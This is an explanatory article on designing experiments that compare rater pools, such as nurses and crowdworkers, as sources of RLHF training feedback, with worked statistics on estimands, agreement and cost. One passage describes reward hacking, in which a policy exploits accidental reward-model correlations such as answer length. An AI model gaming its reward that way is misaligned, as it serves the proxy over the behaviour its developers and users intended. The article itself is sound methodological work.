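# Designing experiments that compare groups of human raters as a source of training feedback for AI

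## How human ratings become training signal, and where a comparison of raters can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but developers cannot write down a rule for one. Typically, a person reads a question and two model-written answers, then picks the better answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

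The developer decides who makes those choices. The raters may be specialists or general crowdworkers, or people from one country rather than another. A rater population is the whole group a developer might hire from, and a rater pool is the set of people a study recruits from that population. Developers want to know about the whole population but only observe the people in the pool.

An imaginary developer has a model that answers health questions from the public. The developer wants to know whether to buy ratings from registered nurses or from general crowdworkers on an online platform, and recruits a pool of each. Both pools rate items, each made up of one health question and two answers. In one item, a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. Answer A is short and lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor. Answer B is longer and warmer but leaves out those signs. All figures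 for this study are illustrative.

### From choices to scores

A reward model takes in a question and an answer and produces a single number, its score for that answer. The raters never supplied such numbers, only choices. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

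The two *r* terms are the scores of answers A and B. Only the gap between them matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty over the whole dataset small.

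Running the formula backwards gives the reward gap that best fits the raters' choices. If 80% of the nurses choose A, that gap is the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39 in favour of A. If only 40% of the crowdworkers choose A, the gap is −0.41, so switching from nurses to crowdworkers would give B the higher reward. Carelessness has a milder effect. If half of the nurses' choices were coin tosses, the share choosing A would fall from 80% to 65% and the gap to 0.62. The signal would be weaker, but A would still have the higher reward.

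In practice, a reward model has to find features of the text that predict choices across thousands of items, rather than fitting each pair separately. If a pool of raters slightly favours longer answers on every topic, the reward model can therefore learn a good deal about length but little about the topics themselves, such as fevers.

### From scores to behaviour

The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favour answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as.

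No rater sees most of these answers, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores alone. This creates a risk of reward hacking, which Gehrmann (2025) describes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* as the policy optimising for accidental correlations in the reward model instead of the behaviour its developers intended. If the crowdworkers' reward model has learned to favour longer answers, the policy may end up writing answers longer than any crowdworker wanted. A flaw that looked trivial in the ratings can therefore have a large effect on the policy. Errors with no consistent direction can look serious in the ratings but have little effect, because they tend to cancel over thousands of choices.

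Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same human choices without a reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the starting model. These changes in probability replace the reward model's scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Why the choice of raters is an open question

Specialists are expensive. Researchers offered expert annotators 250 dollars an hour for the benchmark *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025). Ordinary preference data is also expensive in bulk. Lambert gives about 500,000 dollars as an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor. Suppose the nurses in the imaginary study earn 60 dollars an hour, the crowdworkers earn 15, and both rate 20 items an hour. A budget of 30,000 dollars then buys 10,000 ratings from nurses or 40,000 from crowdworkers. If the nurses' ratings are only slightly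 better, they may not justify the higher price. That depends on what "better" means, which the developer has to decide before collecting any ratings.

A developer can't simply hire the cheapest raters, because people differ in which answers they choose, including answers about health. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants chose three times between two medical chatbots called Verity and Max. Overall, 54% preferred Max, but preferences differed sharply by education. On a scale from 0 (Max) to 1 (Verity), participants with more education averaged 0.64 and those with less averaged 0.28.

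Differences between groups' ratings can carry through to the models trained on them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, and the models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text. The effect was small but consistent across seven model architectures.

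Group averages hide a lot of disagreement. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, totaling 15,000 people, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. Ali and colleagues also found only modest agreement among raters of the same group.

Asking nurses which answer to a health question is better may not be a good way to find out which is safer. Some evidence for this comes from other clinicians. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices between medical answers, made by at least 736 clinicians who also scored the answers on safety and accuracy. The model they preferred most had failing scores in 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, compared with 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models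 did not all answer the same questions, so these percentages can't be used to rank them by safety, but they do show that experts can prefer a model whose answers often get failing scores for harmlessness.

It is easier to argue in theory that expert raters improve training than to show it empirically. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out that standard RLHF treats all feedback as if it came from a single source, although people differ in what they can judge reliably. They simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of a control task. In a simulated walking task, the average final reward was 890 when each comparison went to the most expert teacher and 259 when teachers were picked at random. But the teachers were software, and the program had exact information about how reliable each one was on each comparison, which a developer hiring nurses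 would not have.

Companies that train large models might have better evidence, but they publish little of it. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families from five companies. Some early documents describe how the developers hired and screened their raters. The recent ones contain nothing about this, and some do not mention human preference data. This may be partly because developers now generate much of their training data with models. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

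Public research covers part of this problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 5,323 prompts in which workers of differing expertise supplied four annotations for each item. The paper uses it to test a way of training reward models, not to determine whose ratings to buy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople assessed the same model answers to 30 patient questions. The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored ease of understanding and trustworthiness. This suited the study's aim of testing whether lay trust follows expert judgement, but a developer cannot use the results to determine which group gives better ratings, because the two groups never scored the same qualities.

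### What else could produce a difference

Suppose the developer trains one policy on each pool's ratings, and the nurses' policy gives safer answers. Nursing knowledge may be the reason. But the nurses were paid four times as much, so perhaps they spent longer on each item, and well-paid crowdworkers would have done as well. Pay is then a confound, meaning a difference between the pools, other than the population, that could explain the result. Careful recruiting can remove many confounds, but chance needs separate treatment because it affects every step between the rater and the final measurement.

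| Link | What happens | What chance affects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | The developer recruits a pool from each population | Which nurses and which crowdworkers end up in the study |
| Rating | A rater picks one of two answers | Whether the same rater would pick the same answer next week |
| Dataset | Choices accumulate over a set of items | Which questions and which pairs of answers the set contains |
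| Reward model | Training fits scores to the choices | Random starting values and the order of the data |
| Policy | Training pushes the policy towards high scores | Another random start, and the answers the policy happens to try |
| Measured behaviour | Testers put new questions to the policy and score its answers | Which test questions they use, which answers the policy gives that time, and errors in scoring |

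A large preference dataset can come from only a few people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes the developer's own staff. Chalkidis found pools of 30 to 40 people in the early documents that give a number. In a pool that small, a few unusual raters can affect the whole dataset. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Because they chose whom to remove, the figure overstates the effect of an ordinary redraw of the pool, but it shows that results can depend heavily on who the raters are.

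Recruiting more volunteers does not correct a skew in who volunteers. One volunteer project described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* attracted more than 13,000 contributors, of whom 89.1% identified as male. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and in a survey a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from who takes part.

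The result of a comparison depends partly on which items happen to be included. If both answers to the fever question list the warning signs, nurses and crowdworkers have less to disagree about. A study with many such items could find no gap between the two populations even if they differ greatly on harder questions. A few unusually technical questions could also make the nurses look better than they would on the developer's real traffic.

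Training adds variation even when the ratings stay fixed. In the simulations by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, five runs of one method on a pole-balancing task had an average reward of 396 and a standard deviation of 338. Language models usually vary less, but Lambert reports that the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, can still have a meaningful effect on the final model. He advises teams to run several seeds on their best settings to get the strongest model. That is sensible when building a product, but it can bias a comparison of raters. If the developer trains five policies on the nurses' ratings and two on the crowdworkers', then keeps the best of each, the nurses' ratings have had more chances to produce a lucky run.

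Scores from the final evaluation also vary between runs. Lambert reproduces figures from the team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, who ran each test three times on 14 models. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a typical standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs of the same model, compared with 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Every run used the same questions, and a new set would add more variation.

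The number of raters, items and runs a study needs depends on how much random variation each one adds, and increasing one does not reduce the variation from the others. The agreement across the seven architectures used by Ali and colleagues is good evidence that the gap between women's and men's ratings persists when the model changes. But all seven learned from the same group of women and men, so their agreement cannot show how much the gap would change with new raters.

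## Stating what "better" means before collecting anything

Two teams could test the claim "nurses give better feedback than crowdworkers" and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. One might count how often each pool spots dangerous advice, while the other measures how well each pool predicts what patients like. Medical researchers avoid this problem by defining an estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues warn in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) that a vague question can still produce a precise answer, such as a hazard ratio of 0.73, that does little to help doctors and regulators make decisions. They ask researchers to specify the population, the actions compared, the outcome and the form of the comparison. A developer comparing raters has to decide what the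 ratings are for, what the alternative is, what instructions the raters get, and whether to measure value per rating, per hour or per dollar.

### Use, alternative and instructions

A difference between rater pools can matter a lot for one use and hardly at all for another. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each item. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two pools  chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both pools ranked the six models that had written the answers in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to rank those models could have bought the cheaper ratings. That would be riskier with more models, since Jha estimates that with ten, switching pools would change at least one model's rank with probability 0.86. A reward model would train on the reversed choices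 themselves, although Jha did not test how much harm they do there. The disagreements also don't show which pool was right.

The alternative also needs a precise description, because broad labels like "laypeople" and "physicians" can refer to narrow pools. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ten laypeople had an average age of about 25 and nine of them lived in Europe, while most of the five physicians were at resident level. For a buying decision, the natural alternative is whatever the developer would buy otherwise. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) similarly advise in *Making trials matter* that medical trials meant to guide practice should compare a new treatment with the currently accepted one. The imaginary developer currently buys one crowdworker's rating per item, so the nurses have to do better than that.

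If the instructions only ask which answer is better, the raters have to decide what "better" means. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) illustrates this with a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Raters will prefer different replies depending on whether they put accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance first. If nurses and crowdworkers differ only in these priorities, one extra sentence of instructions could close the gap far more cheaply than hiring nurses.

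Raters' beliefs about the model can also change their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming participants to hold different beliefs about the abilities of a simulated self-driving car affected which driving videos they preferred. The claim should therefore specify the exact wording that both pools see, including any description of the model.

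### What the raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, they help the designers find out either a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the wider population.

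| Role | Example question for the rater | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits the company's policy better? | Raters choose as the designers would have chosen |
| Evidence about facts | Which answer is less likely to leave a seriously ill child untreated? | Choices match independently established facts |
| Evidence about preferences | Which answer would most parents find more reassuring? | Choices reflect the spread of opinion among parents |
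| Authority | Should the model discuss assisted dying with a user who asks? | A fairly chosen, representative group made the decision |

Nurses should be better at judging facts about fever. A representative sample of parents would be a better source on what parents find reassuring. On company policy, the better raters are those who agree more with the designers, and clinical training could make nurses worse at this if it leads them to override the policy. Coyne's example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting raters.

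Even on factual questions, the developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the nurses. The practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as the gold standard. But if the nurses' own ratings are the standard, the nurses will rank first however accurate they are.

When raters have authority, a difference between groups does not necessarily make either group better. Suppose 70% of nurses but only 45% of the public want the model to discuss assisted dying. No reference label can show that one group is mistaken, and Coyne considers both gold labels and measures of agreement between raters inappropriate here. An experiment can still measure the gap and show how a model trained on each group's choices would behave. Ali and colleagues' finding that models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text is useful in this way, but deciding whether women should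 set the acceptable level of toxicity requires a moral or political argument about who has the standing to decide. Nurses have no special standing in Coyne's account, which requires a random or representative group and designers who agree to be bound by its choices.

Many items involve more than one role. In the fever example, the missing warning signs are a matter of fact, while the warmth of the answer is a matter of style, which Coyne would leave largely to the designers. A rater who has to pick one answer must weigh one against the other. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, but concedes that this takes more computing and leaves open how to weigh the results. The imaginary developer follows this advice and limits the claim to safety, treating ratings as evidence about facts.

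### Buying from a supplier or isolating an attribute

Nurses hired through an agency differ from crowdworkers in more than their training. They may be older, earn more per hour and rate after a hospital shift. A developer choosing between the two suppliers gets all these differences together, so the relevant estimand is the total effect of using one recruitment channel instead of the other. The effect of nursing training alone is a different estimand, which compares people with similar pay, age, general education and rating experience. Higher pay would confound an estimate of the training effect, but it is part of the channel effect.

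Treweek and Zwarenstein describe a similar distinction, which the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch drew in the 1960s. Explanatory trials test a mechanism, while pragmatic trials inform a choice between treatments. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* recounts Schwartz and Lellouch's example of a drug that patients take for 30 days to make a cancer more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the control group also waits 30 days, so only the drug differs. In a pragmatic trial, the control group has radiotherapy immediately, as it would in ordinary practice, and any harm from the delay counts against the drug. Similarly, nursing training could improve ratings in general even if the agency's nurses, tired after their shifts, do no better than crowdworkers.

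The same data can support different conclusions under the two estimands. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The reanalysis detected no preference when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but it did detect one when those traits varied with ethnicity. This is only an analogy, because Leavitt studied how people respond to members of different groups, not how well the members do a job. But one of Leavitt's warnings does apply to raters. If two groups overlap very little, an all-else-equal comparison has to rely on cases that are unusual for at least one of them. For example, crowdworkers who match nurses in age, education and usual pay may be untypical of crowdworkers in general.

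A developer renewing a contract or choosing a vendor needs to know the channel effect. The attribute effect matters when deciding whether to teach crowdworkers some of what nurses know, or whether to require a nursing licence when hiring elsewhere. The attribute effect is harder to estimate because nobody can randomly assign people to become nurses, although matching, equal pay and randomly assigned training can help.

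The choice of estimand also determines how to handle careless raters. Hernán and colleagues distinguish the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect if everyone had followed the instructions. Dropping the people who didn't follow them is not a reliable way to estimate the second effect, because those who remain may differ in other ways. To estimate the channel effect, the developer should count every rating a supplier delivers. If the developer always screens raters with attention checks, the screening is part of the channel and should stay in the study.

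### Per rating, per hour or per dollar

Suppose agency fees and licence checks raise the cost of a nurse's hour from 60 to 75 dollars, while a crowdworker's hour still costs 15 with fees included. At 20 items an hour, each rating costs 3.75 dollars from a nurse and 0.75 from a crowdworker, so 3,000 dollars buys 800 ratings from nurses (40 hours) or 4,000 from crowdworkers (200 hours).

Comparing per rating means comparing 800 nurse ratings with 800 crowd ratings, which suits a developer who has a limited number of items to label. Comparing per hour gives the same result here because both pools work at the same speed. If the nurses rated only 12 items an hour, 40 hours would yield 480 nurse ratings. The per-hour comparison matters when few nurses are available. With a fixed budget, the relevant comparison is per dollar, which is 800 nurse ratings against 4,000 crowd ratings.

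Buying more ratings does not make any single rating more accurate. The extra 3,200 crowd ratings are useful only if they are combined, for example by taking a majority vote of five crowdworkers on each of the 800 items or by training a reward model on all 4,000 ratings. Even then, five times as many ratings may not be five times as useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the starting data barely improved its reward model, while adding carefully curated pairs improved it steadily. The paper compared curation methods rather than professions, so this result is not in itself a reason to prefer nurses.

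The hypothetical crowd price is slightly higher than real ones. The Skywork annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of a simpler labelling task, crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per example for three annotations and finished within two days. Students worked for course credit but took several weeks, which could be expensive for a developer with a deadline.

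Conclusions about cost in one place may not hold in another. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a Quebec trial in which pharmacists managed blood-thinning treatment about as well as family doctors but at higher cost. The doctors did this work by telephone, and Quebec did not pay them for it.

### How large a difference would change the decision

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change whom the developer hires. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a school district considering a reading app. Before the study begins, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time.

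Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, describe several ways to set such a figure for medical trials. One weighs the extra cost of a treatment against what a decision-maker would pay for the extra health. The developer can do a similar calculation. A nurse's rating costs 3 dollars more than a crowdworker's. If each wrong label costs the developer 60 dollars on average, mostly in physicians' time to find and correct it, the nurses' extra cost is recovered once they prevent one error in every 20 ratings. The smallest effect of interest is therefore 5 percentage points of accuracy. This calculation applies when each item gets one rating. If the developer compared one nurse with five crowdworkers for the same money, the comparison would already account for the price difference, and requiring a 5-point advantage from the nurses would count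 it twice.

A smaller threshold needs a larger study. Cook and colleagues note that halving the target difference quadruples the sample size in a simple trial that compares two averages. They also found that researchers often seem to choose the target difference for convenience or to fit the budget. A developer who does that may end up with a study that cannot settle the decision.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains how to test such claims with a 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. A treatment is superior if the whole interval lies above zero. The developer requires the whole interval to lie above 5 for the nurses, because a gain of 1 point would not justify their price.

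Crowdworkers are cheaper, so they only need to be non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The agency expects this margin to be smaller than the smallest difference that matters to patients, and does not accept a wider one because of hoped-for advantages in other areas. By the same reasoning, a low price does not justify a wide margin on safety. The developer sets the margin at 3 points.

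| Nurses' accuracy minus crowdworkers' (illustrative) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 6 to 10 | Nurses are superior by enough to justify their price |
| 4 points | 2 to 6 | Nurses are superior, but perhaps not by enough |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.5 | Nurses are superior, but crowdworkers are non-inferior and cheaper |
| 3 points | −3 to 9 | The study is too imprecise to support either choice |

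The last result is easy to misread as showing no difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) cautions that a non-significant result can occur either because the things compared are equivalent or because the study was too small to detect a difference.

Careless work is especially dangerous for non-inferiority claims because vague instructions and inattentive raters tend to make the pools look alike. This makes it harder to show that nurses are superior but easier to conclude wrongly that crowdworkers are good enough. Drug trials can guard against this with a placebo group, which shows whether the trial can detect a difference. A study of raters could add a pool that ought to do worse, such as crowdworkers who get only ten seconds per item. The agency also warns against turning a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial afterwards, when researchers can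 choose a margin to fit the data.

### The claim in full

For the imaginary study, the developer writes:

> On health questions that the public sends to our model, a single rating from our nursing agency identifies the safer of two answers more accurately than a single rating from our crowd platform, by more than 5 percentage points. We will use the ratings to train the model to give safer answers. Both pools rate the same items under the same instruction: "Choose the answer that is less likely to lead to harm, whatever its tone." Each supplier recruits, screens and pays its raters as usual, at a total cost to us of 75 dollars an hour for nurses and 15 for crowdworkers. We count every rating delivered, and we measure accuracy as agreement with reference labels from physicians who belong to neither pool. We will buy from the agency if the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage in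 accuracy lies above 5 points, and stay with the platform if the whole interval lies below 3 points. Any other result leaves the question open.

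## Measuring the quality of the ratings themselves

The developer's claim is based on accuracy, which is a label-level outcome, meaning it is measured on the ratings themselves and not on a model trained with them. Researchers also measure how much raters agree with each other, whether they make the same choice when they see the same item again, and how harshly they score. Measuring any of these costs less than training a model, but they may not predict how good the trained model will be. Each can also make the worse pool of raters look better.

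### Agreement between raters

Agreement between raters is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answers. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes the usual assumption that labels are reliable when several raters agree on them.

Raters can also agree by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree on half the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

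$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them picks each option. Suppose two nurses rate 100 pairs of answers, each picks answer A half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 when raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

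Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among larger pools of raters. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends it when not every rater sees every item, as is normal in large preference datasets.

Both statistics depend on the mix of items. Suppose the two nurses instead flag answers that contain dangerous advice. Each flags 10 answers out of 100, and both flag the same 3. They now agree on 86 answers, more than before, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.22. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which covers the labelling of climate disinformation, therefore also reports positive agreement, which measures the overlap between two raters' flags. For the nurses this is 0.3 (twice the 3 shared flags, divided by the total of 20 flags). Kappas from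 two pools of raters are comparable only if both pools rated the same items. Fixed cut-offs are also doubtful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026) treats agreement as a context-dependent sign of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

Strict rules can produce high agreement on poor labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Low agreement does not always mean that raters made mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates rater error from cases in which an item has several valid readings. For example, parents may disagree about which answer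 is more reassuring because different answers reassure them.

### Random errors and shared errors

One group of raters can agree with each other more than another group does and still give less useful ratings. Suppose each crowdworker picks the safer answer 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. The nurses are each right 80% of the time, but they all miss the same items, perhaps because they learned the same outdated advice.

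Now take a majority vote of five. The crowd's majority is right when at least three of the five are right:

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

The nurses' majority is still right only 80% of the time, because on the items they miss, all five vote for the wrong answer.

| Illustrative result | Crowdworkers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 75% | 80% |
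| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 100% |
| Kappa, if A is the safer answer half the time | 0.25 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 90% | 80% |
| One rater's score against labels that repeat the nurses' mistakes | 65% | 100% |
| Majority of five, against the same labels | 74% | 100% |

One nurse scores 5 points higher than one crowdworker. But five crowdworker ratings cost the same as one nurse rating, and the majority vote of those five scores 10 points higher than the nurse.

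Real crowdworkers share some errors too, since the same confident tone can mislead many of them. Suppose 15% of items fool every crowdworker, their errors on the rest are independent, and each is still right 75% of the time overall. Two crowdworkers then agree on 82% of items, compared with 62.5% if all their errors were independent. But a majority of five is right only 84% of the time instead of 90%, and more votes cannot raise that above 85%. The developer can check for shared errors by plotting the accuracy of one, three, five and nine votes on items with known answers. If the curve flattens well below 100%, the crowdworkers share errors.

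### Who writes the reference labels

Accuracy is the share of ratings that match the reference labels, the judgements that a study treats as correct. Labels written by people outside the groups being compared can still share one group's mistakes. Suppose a study compares nurses with crowdworkers, and the nurses' former teachers write the labels. The teachers and nurses believe the same outdated advice, so 20% of the labels are wrong and every nurse scores 100%. A crowdworker matches 75% of the correct labels and 25% of the wrong ones, and so scores 65%. The nurses appear 35 points more accurate than a crowdworker, when the true difference is 5 points. They also appear 26 points more accurate than the crowd's majority vote, which is actually 10 points more accurate than they are.

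The developer's plan to use physicians is less circular than this, but physicians and nurses learn from many of the same guidelines, so they may share some blind spots. They may also prefer the same style of answer, which is one reason to ask the physicians about harm rather than which answer is better overall.

Mistakes in the reference labels that are unrelated to either pool have the opposite effect and make the pools look more alike. If the physicians are right on 90% of items, a rater with a true accuracy of 80% will match their labels 74% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 75% will match them 70% of the time. The measured gap is then 4 points, although the true gap is 5. The developer wants to see an advantage of more than 5 points, and with these labels the nurses would need a true advantage of more than 6.25 points to show it. The developer therefore has to estimate the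 physicians' accuracy before applying the threshold.

### Finding a reference outside the profession

For some items, anyone can look up the correct answer. If two answers give different maximum daily doses of paracetamol, a research assistant can check the current product label to see which is right. The developer should use as many of these items as possible, but they test only part of what raters need to do. Few questions from worried parents depend on a single number, and a pool of raters that is good at recalling doses may not be good at noticing what an answer leaves out.

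Planted errors can test whether raters recognize the safer of two answers. The developer takes a carefully checked answer and makes a copy with one harmful change, such as a misplaced decimal point or a missing warning about a stiff neck. The original is then safer by construction, whatever any profession thinks. The choice of errors can still bias the test, because nurses, for example, will plant the mistakes that nurses know about. It is better to copy mistakes the model has made before, and to edit the text smoothly enough that clumsy wording doesn't reveal the change.

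The developer can also check ratings against later events. With the users' consent, it could collect old questions for which the eventual diagnosis is known, and show raters only what the parent wrote at the time. If the child turned out to have meningitis, the answer that urged an immediate visit was the safer one. If the set contained only such cases, any rater who always chose the more alarming answer would score well, so it also needs cases in which the child recovered at home and a night in an emergency department would have done more harm than good. This method is slow, and it needs many cases because good advice is sometimes followed by a bad outcome.

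The remaining items have no fact to look up, no planted change and no known outcome, so the developer needs a panel to judge them. Mixing professions, for example by adding pharmacists and researchers who review medical evidence, can make the panel more independent. Panel members should judge each item separately before discussing it, cite evidence, and be allowed to call an item undecidable. They should not see either pool's ratings. Planting errors among the items the panel judges gives a rough estimate of its accuracy, which is needed to correct for the shrinking gap, although real items may be harder.

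The pools' accuracy against each kind of reference is worth reporting separately. If the nurses lead by 10 points against the physicians' labels but only by 2 on planted errors and known outcomes, the training they share with the physicians is a likely reason, though the items may also differ in difficulty.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how experts, crowdworkers and language models rated the same 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Each dataset had its own questions, 21 across the four, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. Three communication experts and three language models each gave 1,050 ratings,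 and crowdworkers gave 2,844 in total.

The researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. The researchers also compared the ratings of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the crowd with the median of the three experts' ratings. The median kappa was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.33 for the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33.) The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset, the experts found the supporter dismissive in some conversations. In 48% of these, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter was validating the other person's emotions or showing understanding.

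The reference was the experts' own median rating, so it was not independent of them. All three experts are also authors of the paper, and one of them trained with another. The language model's prompt included three example conversations with scores from the experts, which the crowdworkers did not get. The results are good evidence that the experts and the model apply a similar standard and that the crowd applies a different one, but they don't show whose standard is better. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating expert ratings as ground truth, and *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), in their university's magazine Kellogg Insight, explains that they measured agreement because there was no objective right answer.

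The people who had asked for support also rated the replies on six of the questions, which provided a reference from outside both groups. The crowd agreed with them at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts at 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a wish to be nice may have inflated both the crowd's and the support seekers' ratings, which would make them similar without any shared insight. That is possible, but the result still matters to a developer who wants people to feel understood, because the recipients are the better authority on that. The experts are the better authority for a developer building a tool to train counsellors in a particular technique.

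Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them close to the experts', which is consistent with the crowdworkers sharing a generous standard. This is weak evidence, though, because conversations had from one to eleven crowdworkers each, and in one dataset they never had more than one.

The study also shows that accuracy scores depend on the rating scale. A scale with more options gives raters more ways to miss by one point. The experts' average F1, an accuracy-like score that combines missed cases with false alarms, was 63.9 on a three-point scale and 32.0 on a seven-point scale, even though their kappa was higher on the seven-point scale.

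### Severity

A severe rater scores the same answers lower than other raters would, and a lenient one scores them higher. The crowd in the empathy study was lenient relative to the experts. Leniency alone lowers a weighted kappa. If the crowd had scored every conversation one point above the experts, kappa would have been below 1 even though the two groups ranked the conversations identically.

The effect of rater severity depends on the rating task. The nurses and crowdworkers choose between two answers, so a nurse who would take two points off both still makes the same choice. Severity becomes a problem when raters score answers one at a time and different raters see different answers. A model can then look worse because harsher raters scored its answers.

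Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, show how to adjust for this. They reanalysed scores from 15 trained raters, who had judged summaries of news articles on seven-point scales. Their model, known as a many-facet Rasch model, describes the odds that a summary gets score *k* and not the score just below it:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty of the criterion} - \text{severity of the rater} - \text{threshold}_k$$

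Because the thresholds differ between raters, the statistical model can also detect people who avoid the ends of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. A single analysis covering all the systems did not work, so the researchers fitted one for each system and call the result a proof of concept. The new order may not be right, but it shows that a ranking can depend on who did the scoring.

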